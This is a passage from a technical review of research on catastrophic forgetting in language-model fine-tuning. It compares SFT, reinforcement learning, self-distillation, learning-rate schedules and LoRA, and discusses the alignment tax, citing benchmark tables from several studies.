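| Both rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Everything on the first | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
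| Everything on the second | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

The KL is in nats (natural-log units). Rescaling gives a KL of log(1/0.6) = 0.51, the lowest possible for any distribution over correct answers. Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers gives the same distribution. SFT can produce the distribution in any row, depending on which answers the examples contain.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL converges to the rescaled distribution. Their proof concerns KL(new ‖ base), whereas their law of forgetting uses KL(base ‖ new). In this example, rescaling gives a lower KL in both directions than moving most of the probability to the second answer. If the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.01, KL(base ‖ new) is 1.18 after rescaling, compared with 2.63 if the second answer has a probability of 0.98 and the first 0.01.

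A bigger problem is that the proof assumes the model fits the surviving correct answers almost exactly after each round of sampling. Ordinary policy gradient takes a small step instead. If it adjusts the three logits directly, each logit moves in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward starts at 0.6, so the first answer's logit rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 units and the second's by only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. By the time 99% of answers are correct, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.11. KL(new ‖ base) is then 0.59, compared with a minimum of 0.46 at that accuracy, so RL comes fairly close to the nearest solution here but does not reach it.

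### Fresh samples or negative examples?

To find out whether GRPO's advantage over SFT comes from using fresh answers or from pushing down wrong ones, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Answers from the current model | Answers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's correct fresh answers, so it uses no negative examples, yet it retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, a close relative of DPO, uses negative examples without fresh samples, and it forgot about as much as SFT. The protection against forgetting therefore came from fresh samples rather than negative examples.

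In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. They trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Each table cell shows the gain on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. Unlike GRPO, plain REINFORCE does not compare rewards within a group.

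| Model and training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
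| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned more than twice as much as SFT and forgot nothing, so learning less can't explain its advantage there. On instruction following, SFT learned more, and the comparison is less clear. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused severe forgetting even when it used correct answers that the model had written before training began. After training on MMLU this way, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 11.9 for SFT on answers from a much larger model and 0.5 for GRPO. This is surprising because the model's own answers should be nearly ideal training data. They follow the base model's proportions, and a model that matched those proportions exactly would have the rescaled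 distribution. The forgetting may be because each prompt had at most five stored answers. Cross-entropy training can keep raising the probability of those few answers until the model has memorised them, long after it has matched the base model's proportions. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of every pass, it matched or exceeded SFT's score on the new task with little or no forgetting.

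### Why mode-seeking might protect old knowledge

SFT minimises a forward KL, while RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL to its ideal policy. The usual intuition is that this should make RL forget more, because reverse KL is mode-seeking: a policy trained on it can concentrate on one peak of probability and lose the others. Forward KL is mode-covering, so it favours a policy that includes every peak.

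Chen and colleagues simulated forward and reverse KL using one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, forward KL preserved more old knowledge, as the usual intuition predicts. By the time the model's overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, its overlap with old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The result reversed when the model began with two curves, a large one over the old knowledge and a smaller one partway to the new task. Reverse KL moved the small curve to the new task and left the large one almost intact. Forward KL moved probability out of the large curve to cover the new task sooner, which reduced overlap with old knowledge by 0.12.

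A language model has many kinds of behaviour and probably resembles the second case more than the first. But the two-curve simulation ran forward KL at 15 times the learning rate of reverse KL. At the same rate as reverse KL, forward KL did not reach the new task within the 1,000 steps allowed. When Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, reverse KL began to forget too.

These measurements also weaken the case for the KL law. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forgetting and KL(base ‖ new) was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on other tasks, but after SFT on its own stored MMLU answers it had a lower KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. Within each task, GRPO still had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, so KL may predict forgetting fairly well within a task but poorly across tasks. It can fail even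 on a single task, as in the coding-agent experiment, where a KL penalty reduced drift without improving retention.

### Self-distillation

RL needs a reward, but developers often have only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training by using one model in two roles. The student sees only the question. The teacher sees the question and the example answer, with an instruction to write an answer of its own. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), repeats these steps:

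1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the student's new weights.

In theory, step 3 minimises a reverse KL, which makes SDFT equivalent to RL with a reward for each token. The reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If seeing the example raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3 = 1.10. If it lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.03, the reward is −2.30. In practice, forward KL worked better, still using the student's answers.

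On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems on its own and, unsurprisingly, all of them with the example answer in its prompt. The model with the answer in its prompt serves as the teacher, and it diverged from the base model by only 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same examples. The teacher therefore gives the student correct answers that are close to what the student would already write.

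In the main continual-learning test, one model learned tool use, chemistry and medicine in turn. With SDFT, it improved at each new subject and kept its skill in the earlier ones. With SFT, its score on each subject fell once training moved on to the next. SDFT also worked better when Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, was trained on medical answers without reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length.

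These results probably overstate SDFT's advantage in retention, because Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task. SDFT also took about four times as long to train as SFT, and the student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." that make sense only for the teacher.

### Skipping what there is nothing to learn from

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, so if they all earn the same reward, the scores are zero and the weights don't change. The model trains only on prompts that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. SFT pushes the model toward the example every time, even when the model already answers well or the example is far beyond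 its ability.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, was trained on seven tasks in sequence. On average, a task's final score was 10.4 points below its best score with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. However, SFT used ten times GRPO's learning rate and ended with a much higher score on questions about medical images (62.2% versus 41.3%). The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much each method forgets when both improve equally on the new tasks.

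Chen and colleagues object that plain REINFORCE, which has no comparison within a group, also forgets little. The objection is weaker than it looks, because on-policy sampling has much the same effect without the comparison. Suppose a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and both are correct. Sampling A pushes A's logit up by 0.3, and sampling B pushes it down by 0.7. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so the model doesn't change, apart from sampling noise. SFT on a stored copy of B would push B's logit up by 0.7. Selective updating may therefore be one of the ways on-policy sampling protects a model, rather than an alternative explanation.

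One of Lai and colleagues' tests fits their account poorly. They removed the prompts on which the model had failed in every trial attempt, expecting training to become more stable. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points but stayed well below SFT's.

### Which strategies survive training?

A theory from October 2026 explains both why RL usually forgets less and why it sometimes forgets anyway. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, treat an answer as two choices, first a strategy and then its execution. RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training questions and keeps the base model's preferences among them. SFT strengthens only the strategies that the examples demonstrate. On a new question, let M be the set of strategies that work and S the set with the most support from related training questions. After RL, the probability of choosing a strategy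 that works is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Take a base model that uses algebra with probability 0.5, enumeration with 0.3 and a diagram with 0.2. Algebra and enumeration both work on the training questions, but the SFT examples use only algebra. If a new question leads the model to the same preferences as the training questions, its chance of choosing a strategy that works is:

| The only strategy that works on the new question | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
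|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Enumeration | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Diagram | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

SFT does best when its examples happen to suit the new question. RL is safer because it keeps more strategies, but it too suppresses any that training never rewarded.

The theory assumes that the list of strategies is fixed, that training doesn't change the features, and that the KL penalty is tiny but not zero. Without the penalty, the model collapses onto whichever working strategy was most likely at the start, as the small-step calculation with two correct answers also suggests.

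Cheng and colleagues found signs of this narrowing in real models. After RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, the average number of distinct strategies that Qwen3-14B used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training improved performance in one model family, Qwen or Gemma, and worsened it in the other, so RL caused forgetting in some cases. SFT usually caused more, though its learning rate was 50 times RL's.

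### When good answers are almost absent

On-policy training can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%. If it never succeeds, a reward for correctness alone contains no information about what to do differently. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, training on prompts where the model had no initial successes helped at first and then made the model worse.

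A model that rarely solves a problem can still solve it at least once if given enough attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, Qwen3-14B solved 3.8% of problems in a single attempt, but 34.0% in at least one of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics, these figures rose to 9.9% and 51.0%. Cheng and colleagues show that making rare strategies more likely can produce such a gain without creating new ones.

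New facts are harder to learn this way, because even extensive sampling is unlikely to produce the details of an event that happened after pretraining. SDFT addresses this by giving the teacher the facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions about natural disasters from 2025, none of which it could answer beforehand. After training, it answered 89% fully correctly with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, it scored 98% with SDFT and 80% with SFT.

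SDFT depends on a teacher that can make use of the example. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the teacher was too weak and SDFT did worse than SFT on chemistry. SDFT did better than SFT by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven points with 14 billion. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, which requires text very unlike the student's usual output.

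Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, studied tasks that contradict a model's habits. In one, the compass is secretly rotated by 90 degrees, so that one cell down from (−2, 3) is (−3, 3) instead of (−2, 2). Both models began below 2% accuracy. Across 1,200 runs, the researchers varied, among other things, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers. Who wrote them made little difference on ordinary tasks, but on the contradictory ones, the teacher's answers taught the student much more and left its general abilities almost unchanged.

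This counts against the view that a model must train on its own current samples to avoid forgetting. Text from a copy of the model that has seen the answer may be close enough to the student's usual outputs to protect old abilities, while containing behaviour that the student would never have found by itself. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) notes that earlier theories do not explain how hints like this answer affect what the student learns. SFT still reached the highest accuracy on most of Zuin and colleagues' tasks, but most versions of self-distillation kept more general ability than SFT at the accuracy they reached.

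## How much of the forgetting comes from the learning rate?

In several published comparisons, most of it. Joshi and colleagues reran four of the SFT experiments in which Chen and colleagues had found severe forgetting. They changed only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each step. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on other tasks:

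| Model and training task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

GRPO still caused less forgetting on the smaller model, but the difference was 3 to 4 points instead of more than 20. Low learning rates have worked less well when the training data consist of facts new to the model, where they prevented much of the learning along with the forgetting.

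### Same loss, different pressure

Training with the same cross-entropy loss can fit the examples closely or loosely, depending on the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights can change.

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so halving the whole loss, unlike halving the learning rate, leaves the steps almost unchanged. A reweighted loss therefore works mainly by changing how much tokens count relative to one another. Similarly, when Prashant and colleagues lowered their cap on the gradient's length a hundredfold, accuracy on the new task fell only from 83.5% to 81.8%, and the average drop on other tests shrank only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

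One pair of runs by Joshi and colleagues shows how much the settings matter. Both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two passes over 4,046 examples of tool use:

| | Gentle run | Aggressive run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 16 | 64 |
| Steps | 506 | 126 |
| Rate × steps | 0.0051 | 0.0063 |
| Rate × square root of steps | 0.00022 | 0.00056 |
| Tool-use score (41.2 before training) | 66.3 | 67.4 |
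| Average of six other tests (65.0 before) | 63.5 | 54.3 |

The gentle run scored 1.03 points lower than the aggressive run on tool use, which is one question in a test of 97, and 9.27 points higher on the other tests. Most of the difference on the other tests came from instruction following, where the score fell from 73.3 to 40.1 in the aggressive run but only to 69.9 in the gentle run.

Luo and colleagues use the two products in the table to estimate how far a weight moves when the steps all point the same way and when they point in random directions. Steady movement would be about equal in the two runs, but random movement, which they blame for the slow erosion of internal representations, would be 2.5 times as large in the aggressive run. The estimates are rough, and larger batches also make the steps less random.

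### Small rates on medical calculations

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already argued that many reports of severe forgetting came from high learning rates. They trained three models with three to four billion weights on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked reasoning, such as computing a patient's stroke risk from a short note. For retention they used instruction following, school mathematics and programming. The scores below are averages over the three models:

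| Method | Medical, rate 0.000001 | Other tests, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | Other tests, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Average of original and tuned weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

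With plain SFT, the higher learning rate raised the medical score by 2.4 points and lowered scores on the other tests by 31 points. For Gemma 3 4B, the medical score was slightly lower at the higher rate, and the average on the other tests fell from 67.3 to 26.6.

Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) is Lin and colleagues' own method. It looks for token weights that favour low-loss tokens without concentrating on a few of them. If ℓ is a token's loss, the weights minimise

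$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

subject to adding up to 1. The solution is proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ), which equals p^(1/τ) for a token with probability p. TALR uses p^(1/τ) directly, sets τ to the median of the average losses of the answers in each batch, and never lets a weight fall below 0.01. With τ = 2, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.32. With τ = 0.5 it gets 0.01.

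When τ = 1, the weight is p, so TALR is the same as Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) except for the floor. On Qwen3-4B at the higher learning rate, fixing τ at 1 gave a medical score of at most 21.7, while the adaptive version reached 58.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to a fixed τ giving hard tokens too little weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because the adaptive τ gives those tokens even less weight whenever the median loss is below 1.

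TALR helped at the higher learning rate, scoring 12 points above plain SFT on the other tests and 1.6 points below it on the medical task. But lowering the rate helped more. Plain SFT at the lower rate scored within a point of high-rate TALR on the medical task and 19 points above it on the other tests.

Small rates have limits too. In a further experiment, a rate of 0.0000005 held back learning and 0.000005 worked best. Low rates can also take patience, since Gemma's medical score at 0.000001 peaked only after about 12 passes through the data. And Lin and colleagues' theory does not promise that forgetting disappears as the steps shrink. For a fixed gain Δ on the new task and an effective step size λ, it bounds the increase in loss on old tasks by

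$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where the two constants depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. Prashant and colleagues add that the proof approximates each update, and that the errors accumulate as smaller steps require more of them.

### Choosing settings for retention

Joshi and colleagues tested this more broadly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions with seven learning rates and three batch sizes, running every combination with three random seeds. They measured retention in nine categories: programming, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and refusal of harmful prompts.

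These are the results when they chose the settings by the sum of the new-task gain and the average change on the suite:

| Task and method | New-task gain | Average of nine categories | Refusal of harmful prompts | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | +34.6 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | +37.0 | −3.2 | −4.3 | −8.1 |
| Tool use, SFT | +28.5 | −2.8 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
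| Tool use, self-distillation | +28.5 | −2.1 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| Bar exam, SFT | +23.3 | −9.9 | −12.0 | −10.9 |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | +26.7 | −5.4 | −6.3 | −9.8 |

Self-distillation is an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer teaches the model. On chemistry and tool use, ordinary SFT did about as well as self-distillation. On the bar exam, the self-distilled model learned more than the SFT model and forgot about half as much. The bar-exam scores partly reflect memorization, because many test questions are rewordings of training questions.

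The method of choosing settings made a large difference. On chemistry, picking the settings with the best chemistry score would have raised SFT's score on that task by another 2.2 points but lowered its suite score by another 7.1. Self-distillation had a similar problem on the bar exam, where gaining another 0.1 points meant losing 3.1 on the suite. But on all three tasks, self-distillation had a wider range of learning rates than SFT between the first noticeable forgetting (a drop of 2 points) and catastrophic forgetting (12 points). That margin would help a developer who can do only one or two runs, although Joshi and colleagues estimate that self-distillation takes almost twice as long to train.

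The models got worse mainly at tasks where they had to write out an answer. All six models in the table stayed within 0.4 points of their starting score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. After bar-exam training, instruction following fell by about 23 points with either method. Lin and colleagues also found smaller losses on multiple-choice tests.

Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. This counts against the idea that the distance the weights move explains the forgetting. They don't report tracking the KL divergence from the base model on the new task's prompts, which predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

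Without such a warning, a developer has to test old abilities directly, but a few tests may be enough. On all three tasks, testing only MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts led to the same choice of settings as running the full suite. Joshi and colleagues picked these three tests using the chemistry results, so only the other two tasks were an independent check. A simple search that lowered the learning rate whenever the suite score fell by more than 2 points tried four settings per task instead of 21. It chose the same settings for chemistry and tool use, but its choice for the bar exam had a combined score 2.7 points lower.

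### Why large steps forget more at the same loss

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether higher learning rates cause more forgetting simply because the models fit the examples better. They trained four models with about one billion weights on answers that people had preferred in conversations with an assistant, and measured retention with six multiple-choice tests. Among models with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates scored lower on the tests.

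At any given loss, the internal representations of models trained at higher learning rates had also changed more. Rofin and colleagues measured this by finding the main directions along which a model's internal activations vary, before and after training, and averaging the angles between the two sets. The average is zero for identical models.

To explain this, they measured the effect of individual steps. As they lengthened a step, the angle grew roughly in proportion, but the loss fell by less and less. A long step therefore alters the representations more for the same reduction in loss. But this can't be the full explanation. In a valley with a single direction, one long step and ten short ones that end at the same point move the model equally far. The extra change must come from overshooting, or from movement in directions that do little to lower the loss.

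Models with equal training loss can also differ in how much they improve on new examples of the task. Rofin and colleagues deliberately left out performance on new examples, so although their result shows that the learning rate affects forgetting beyond its effect on fit, it doesn't show which rate gives the best trade-off between improvement and forgetting.

### FINCH and the invented authors

Prashant and colleagues agree that large steps are dangerous, but object to a small rate throughout training. Their schedule, FINCH, holds roughly constant the product in their bound on forgetting per step, the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss:

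$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_i + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

Here L̄ is a running average of recent batch losses, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The learning rate is half the base rate at a loss of 4 and twice the base rate at a loss of 0.25, up to a maximum of 0.00005. FINCH starts with a low rate and raises it as the model learns, whereas ordinary schedules reach their highest rate after a short warm-up, when the loss is still high, and then reduce it. Unlike DFT or TALR, FINCH does not change the loss function, so surprising tokens keep their full weight within each batch.

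The main test used questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whose biographies no model could have seen before. Each cell gives accuracy on the author questions, then the average change on four other tests (commonsense, pronouns, instruction following and MMLU):

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
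| DFT | 55.8 / −1.1 | 58.8 / −4.2 |
| TALR | 62.5 / −2.5 | 63.3 / −4.8 |
| FLOW | 77.5 / −8.0 | 76.0 / −12.2 |
| Masking unlikely tokens | 53.8 / +0.6 | 50.8 / −3.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5 / −5.4 | 82.8 / −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

On Qwen3-4B, FINCH learned as much as SFT and lost nothing on average. DFT and masking barely learned the facts, as expected, since they suppress tokens like the name of an invented author's birthplace. On both models, TALR learned less and forgot more than SFT at a small learning rate, so its advantage over plain SFT did not carry over to this task.

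The four-test average misses some damage. Qwen3-4B's TruthfulQA score fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with SFT. The model's stated confidence also became less accurate with both, and its Brier score, an error measure for which lower is better, rose by 9.1 with FINCH and 14.7 with SFT. SFT also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by 19.6 points, whereas Joshi and colleagues' experiments mostly found no such damage on multiple-choice tests.

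Other evidence supports being careful at the start of training. Rofin and colleagues found that representations shifted fastest in the first steps, and Joshi and colleagues report that catastrophic forgetting begins early. But a longer warm-up might provide the same protection without tracking the loss. The ordinary schedules that Prashant and colleagues used for comparison warmed up over only the first 5% of steps, so their experiments can't show whether the protection comes from tracking the loss or just from a slower start.

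The way they chose the settings also matters. For SFT and most of the other methods, they picked the model with the best score on the new task, which is the practice that Joshi and colleagues warn against. This may explain why averaging the original and tuned weights, which usually protects old abilities, led to more forgetting than SFT on the invented authors (15.7 points against 9.6 on Qwen3-4B). Averaging halves the change in the weights, so selection by new-task score may have favoured a run with a very large change to compensate.

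### Does new information explain the disagreement?

The small-rate runs escape that criticism, because Prashant and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation data. Joshi and colleagues also report the best SFT gain within a 2-point budget, so the two studies can be put side by side, although their retention tests differ:

| Task | Model | Gain at best new-task score | Gain with about 2 points of forgetting or less | Share kept |
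|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 94% |
| Tool use | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 25.1 | 88% |
| Chemistry | Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 27.5 | 83% |
| Chemistry | Llama 3 8B | 17.5 | 13.4 | 77% |
| Invented authors | Llama 3 8B | 30.5 | 16.7 | 55% |
| Invented authors | Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 12.3 | 41% |
| Bar exam | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 7.3 | 31% |

On the chemistry dataset that both studies used, they largely agree that SFT at a low learning rate keeps most of the gain. It keeps less on the invented authors, which supports the view that new information is the difficulty. The bar exam fits this view less well, since legal rules are hardly new to a large language model. But its reworded test questions reward memorising particular answers, so the amount to memorise may matter more than novelty.

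Lin and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. In the theory, for a fixed limit on forgetting, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of low-probability tokens per example, so four times as many such tokens would halve it. They saw a similar pattern in a shopping dataset, where training on the bare label (such as "substitute") tolerated a learning rate of 0.000005, while training on the label with written reasoning needed a lower one. New facts add many surprising tokens, which require smaller steps and also give the model more to learn.

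Smaller steps are a problem only if training stops too soon, and Prashant and colleagues stopped after at most five passes. Some of the missing gain on the invented authors might have appeared with more training, as it did for Gemma on medical calculations. But on chemistry, Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass at a low rate added only a little and did not match two passes at a higher rate, though three passes is still a short test.

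Results for language adaptation were mixed. Prashant and colleagues also trained on instructions in Galician, which is rare in pretraining data, and had a judge model compare each answer with the original model's. Llama 3 8B won or tied 94% of comparisons after training at a low learning rate and 97% after ordinary SFT. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 77.5% and 89%. With FINCH, Llama reached 98.5% and Qwen 90%, and their scores on the other tests fell by an average of 0.5 and 2.4 points. A low rate was enough, at least for Llama, to learn most of what the task required.

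### LoRA as a limit on fitting

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) gave early evidence that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. At high rank, however, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less.

Later tests mostly support the claim that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Across Prashant and colleagues' three tasks and two models, LoRA forgot less than ordinary SFT in all six cases and learned less in four. When it learned about as much as SFT, it reduced forgetting only modestly. On Galician, Qwen3-4B's other scores fell by 13.4 points with LoRA and 14.3 with SFT. On chemistry, LoRA forgot far less than SFT (2.1 points against 10.9), but its chemistry score was also 10.8 points lower. Full fine-tuning at a small learning rate did better than that LoRA run on both measures. It scored 56.7 on chemistry against LoRA's 51.7,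 and its other scores rose by 0.6 points. On Llama, LoRA learned slightly more chemistry than full fine-tuning at the small rate but forgot 2 points more.

Results for LoRA also vary with the settings. In Lin and colleagues' medical experiments, LoRA learned very little, and Gemma's average on the other tests was only 12.4. Their tables list LoRA at the same two learning rates as full fine-tuning. These may have been too low for LoRA, since Prashant and colleagues tried rates of 0.0002 and above. In Marek and colleagues' experiment on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Restricting the trainable weights therefore does not reliably keep a change local, and these comparisons give no good reason to prefer it to a well-chosen learning rate, except to save memory.

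### Catastrophic overtraining

The same learning rate can cause more forgetting in one model than in another. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can produce a model that is better before fine-tuning but worse after it, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues attribute this effect to sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

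For a loss of ½hw², where w is a single weight and h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The weight therefore shrinks toward the minimum only if ηh is less than 2. A learning rate of 0.1 is stable up to a curvature of 20, and a rate of 0.01 up to 200. In many networks, sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) rises during training until it reaches about this limit. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, which raises the limit and lets the model settle in a sharper region. Fine-tuning at a given rate then disturbs the model more than it would in a flatter region.

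Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B were pretrained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. In both models, sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Marek and colleagues' experiments support limited capacity as a cause of forgetting in small and heavily pretrained models, but it would not by itself explain a sudden jump, because the amount of text a model has absorbed grows steadily.

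Rofin and colleagues tested directly whether lowering the learning rate causes sharpness, but the results did not confirm it. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed much the same course in both runs and even seemed to decline slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the different training text disturbed them, and they do not claim to have shown a causal link.

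## What does alignment training cost in other capabilities?

Measured losses from alignment training range from nothing to about two-thirds of a model's reasoning score. The training data and settings explain much of that range, and the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning seems to explain less.

The idea of an alignment tax comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as the concern that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Askell and colleagues first measured the tax for a very mild intervention, a prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python, but it made models with 13 and 52 billion weights better. It made models of every size slightly worse at Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.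 Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment methods might reduce capabilities more.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

They did. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022, first with SFT and then with RL on a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, write the objective that the RL stage maximises as

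$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The first part is the reward r minus a KL penalty, which holds the model near its SFT version on the answers it writes to customers' prompts. The second part is ordinary training on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, and compared the result with a version that had no pretraining term (γ = 0). These are the scores of the models with 175 billion weights, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

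| Test | GPT-3 | RL without pretraining text | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text to RL training recovered most of the performance lost during RL, and people liked the model's answers about as much as they did without the added text. It recovered less when the prompts contained no worked examples. On DROP with such prompts, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RL model trained without the added text scored 13.1, and the one trained with it scored 15.2.

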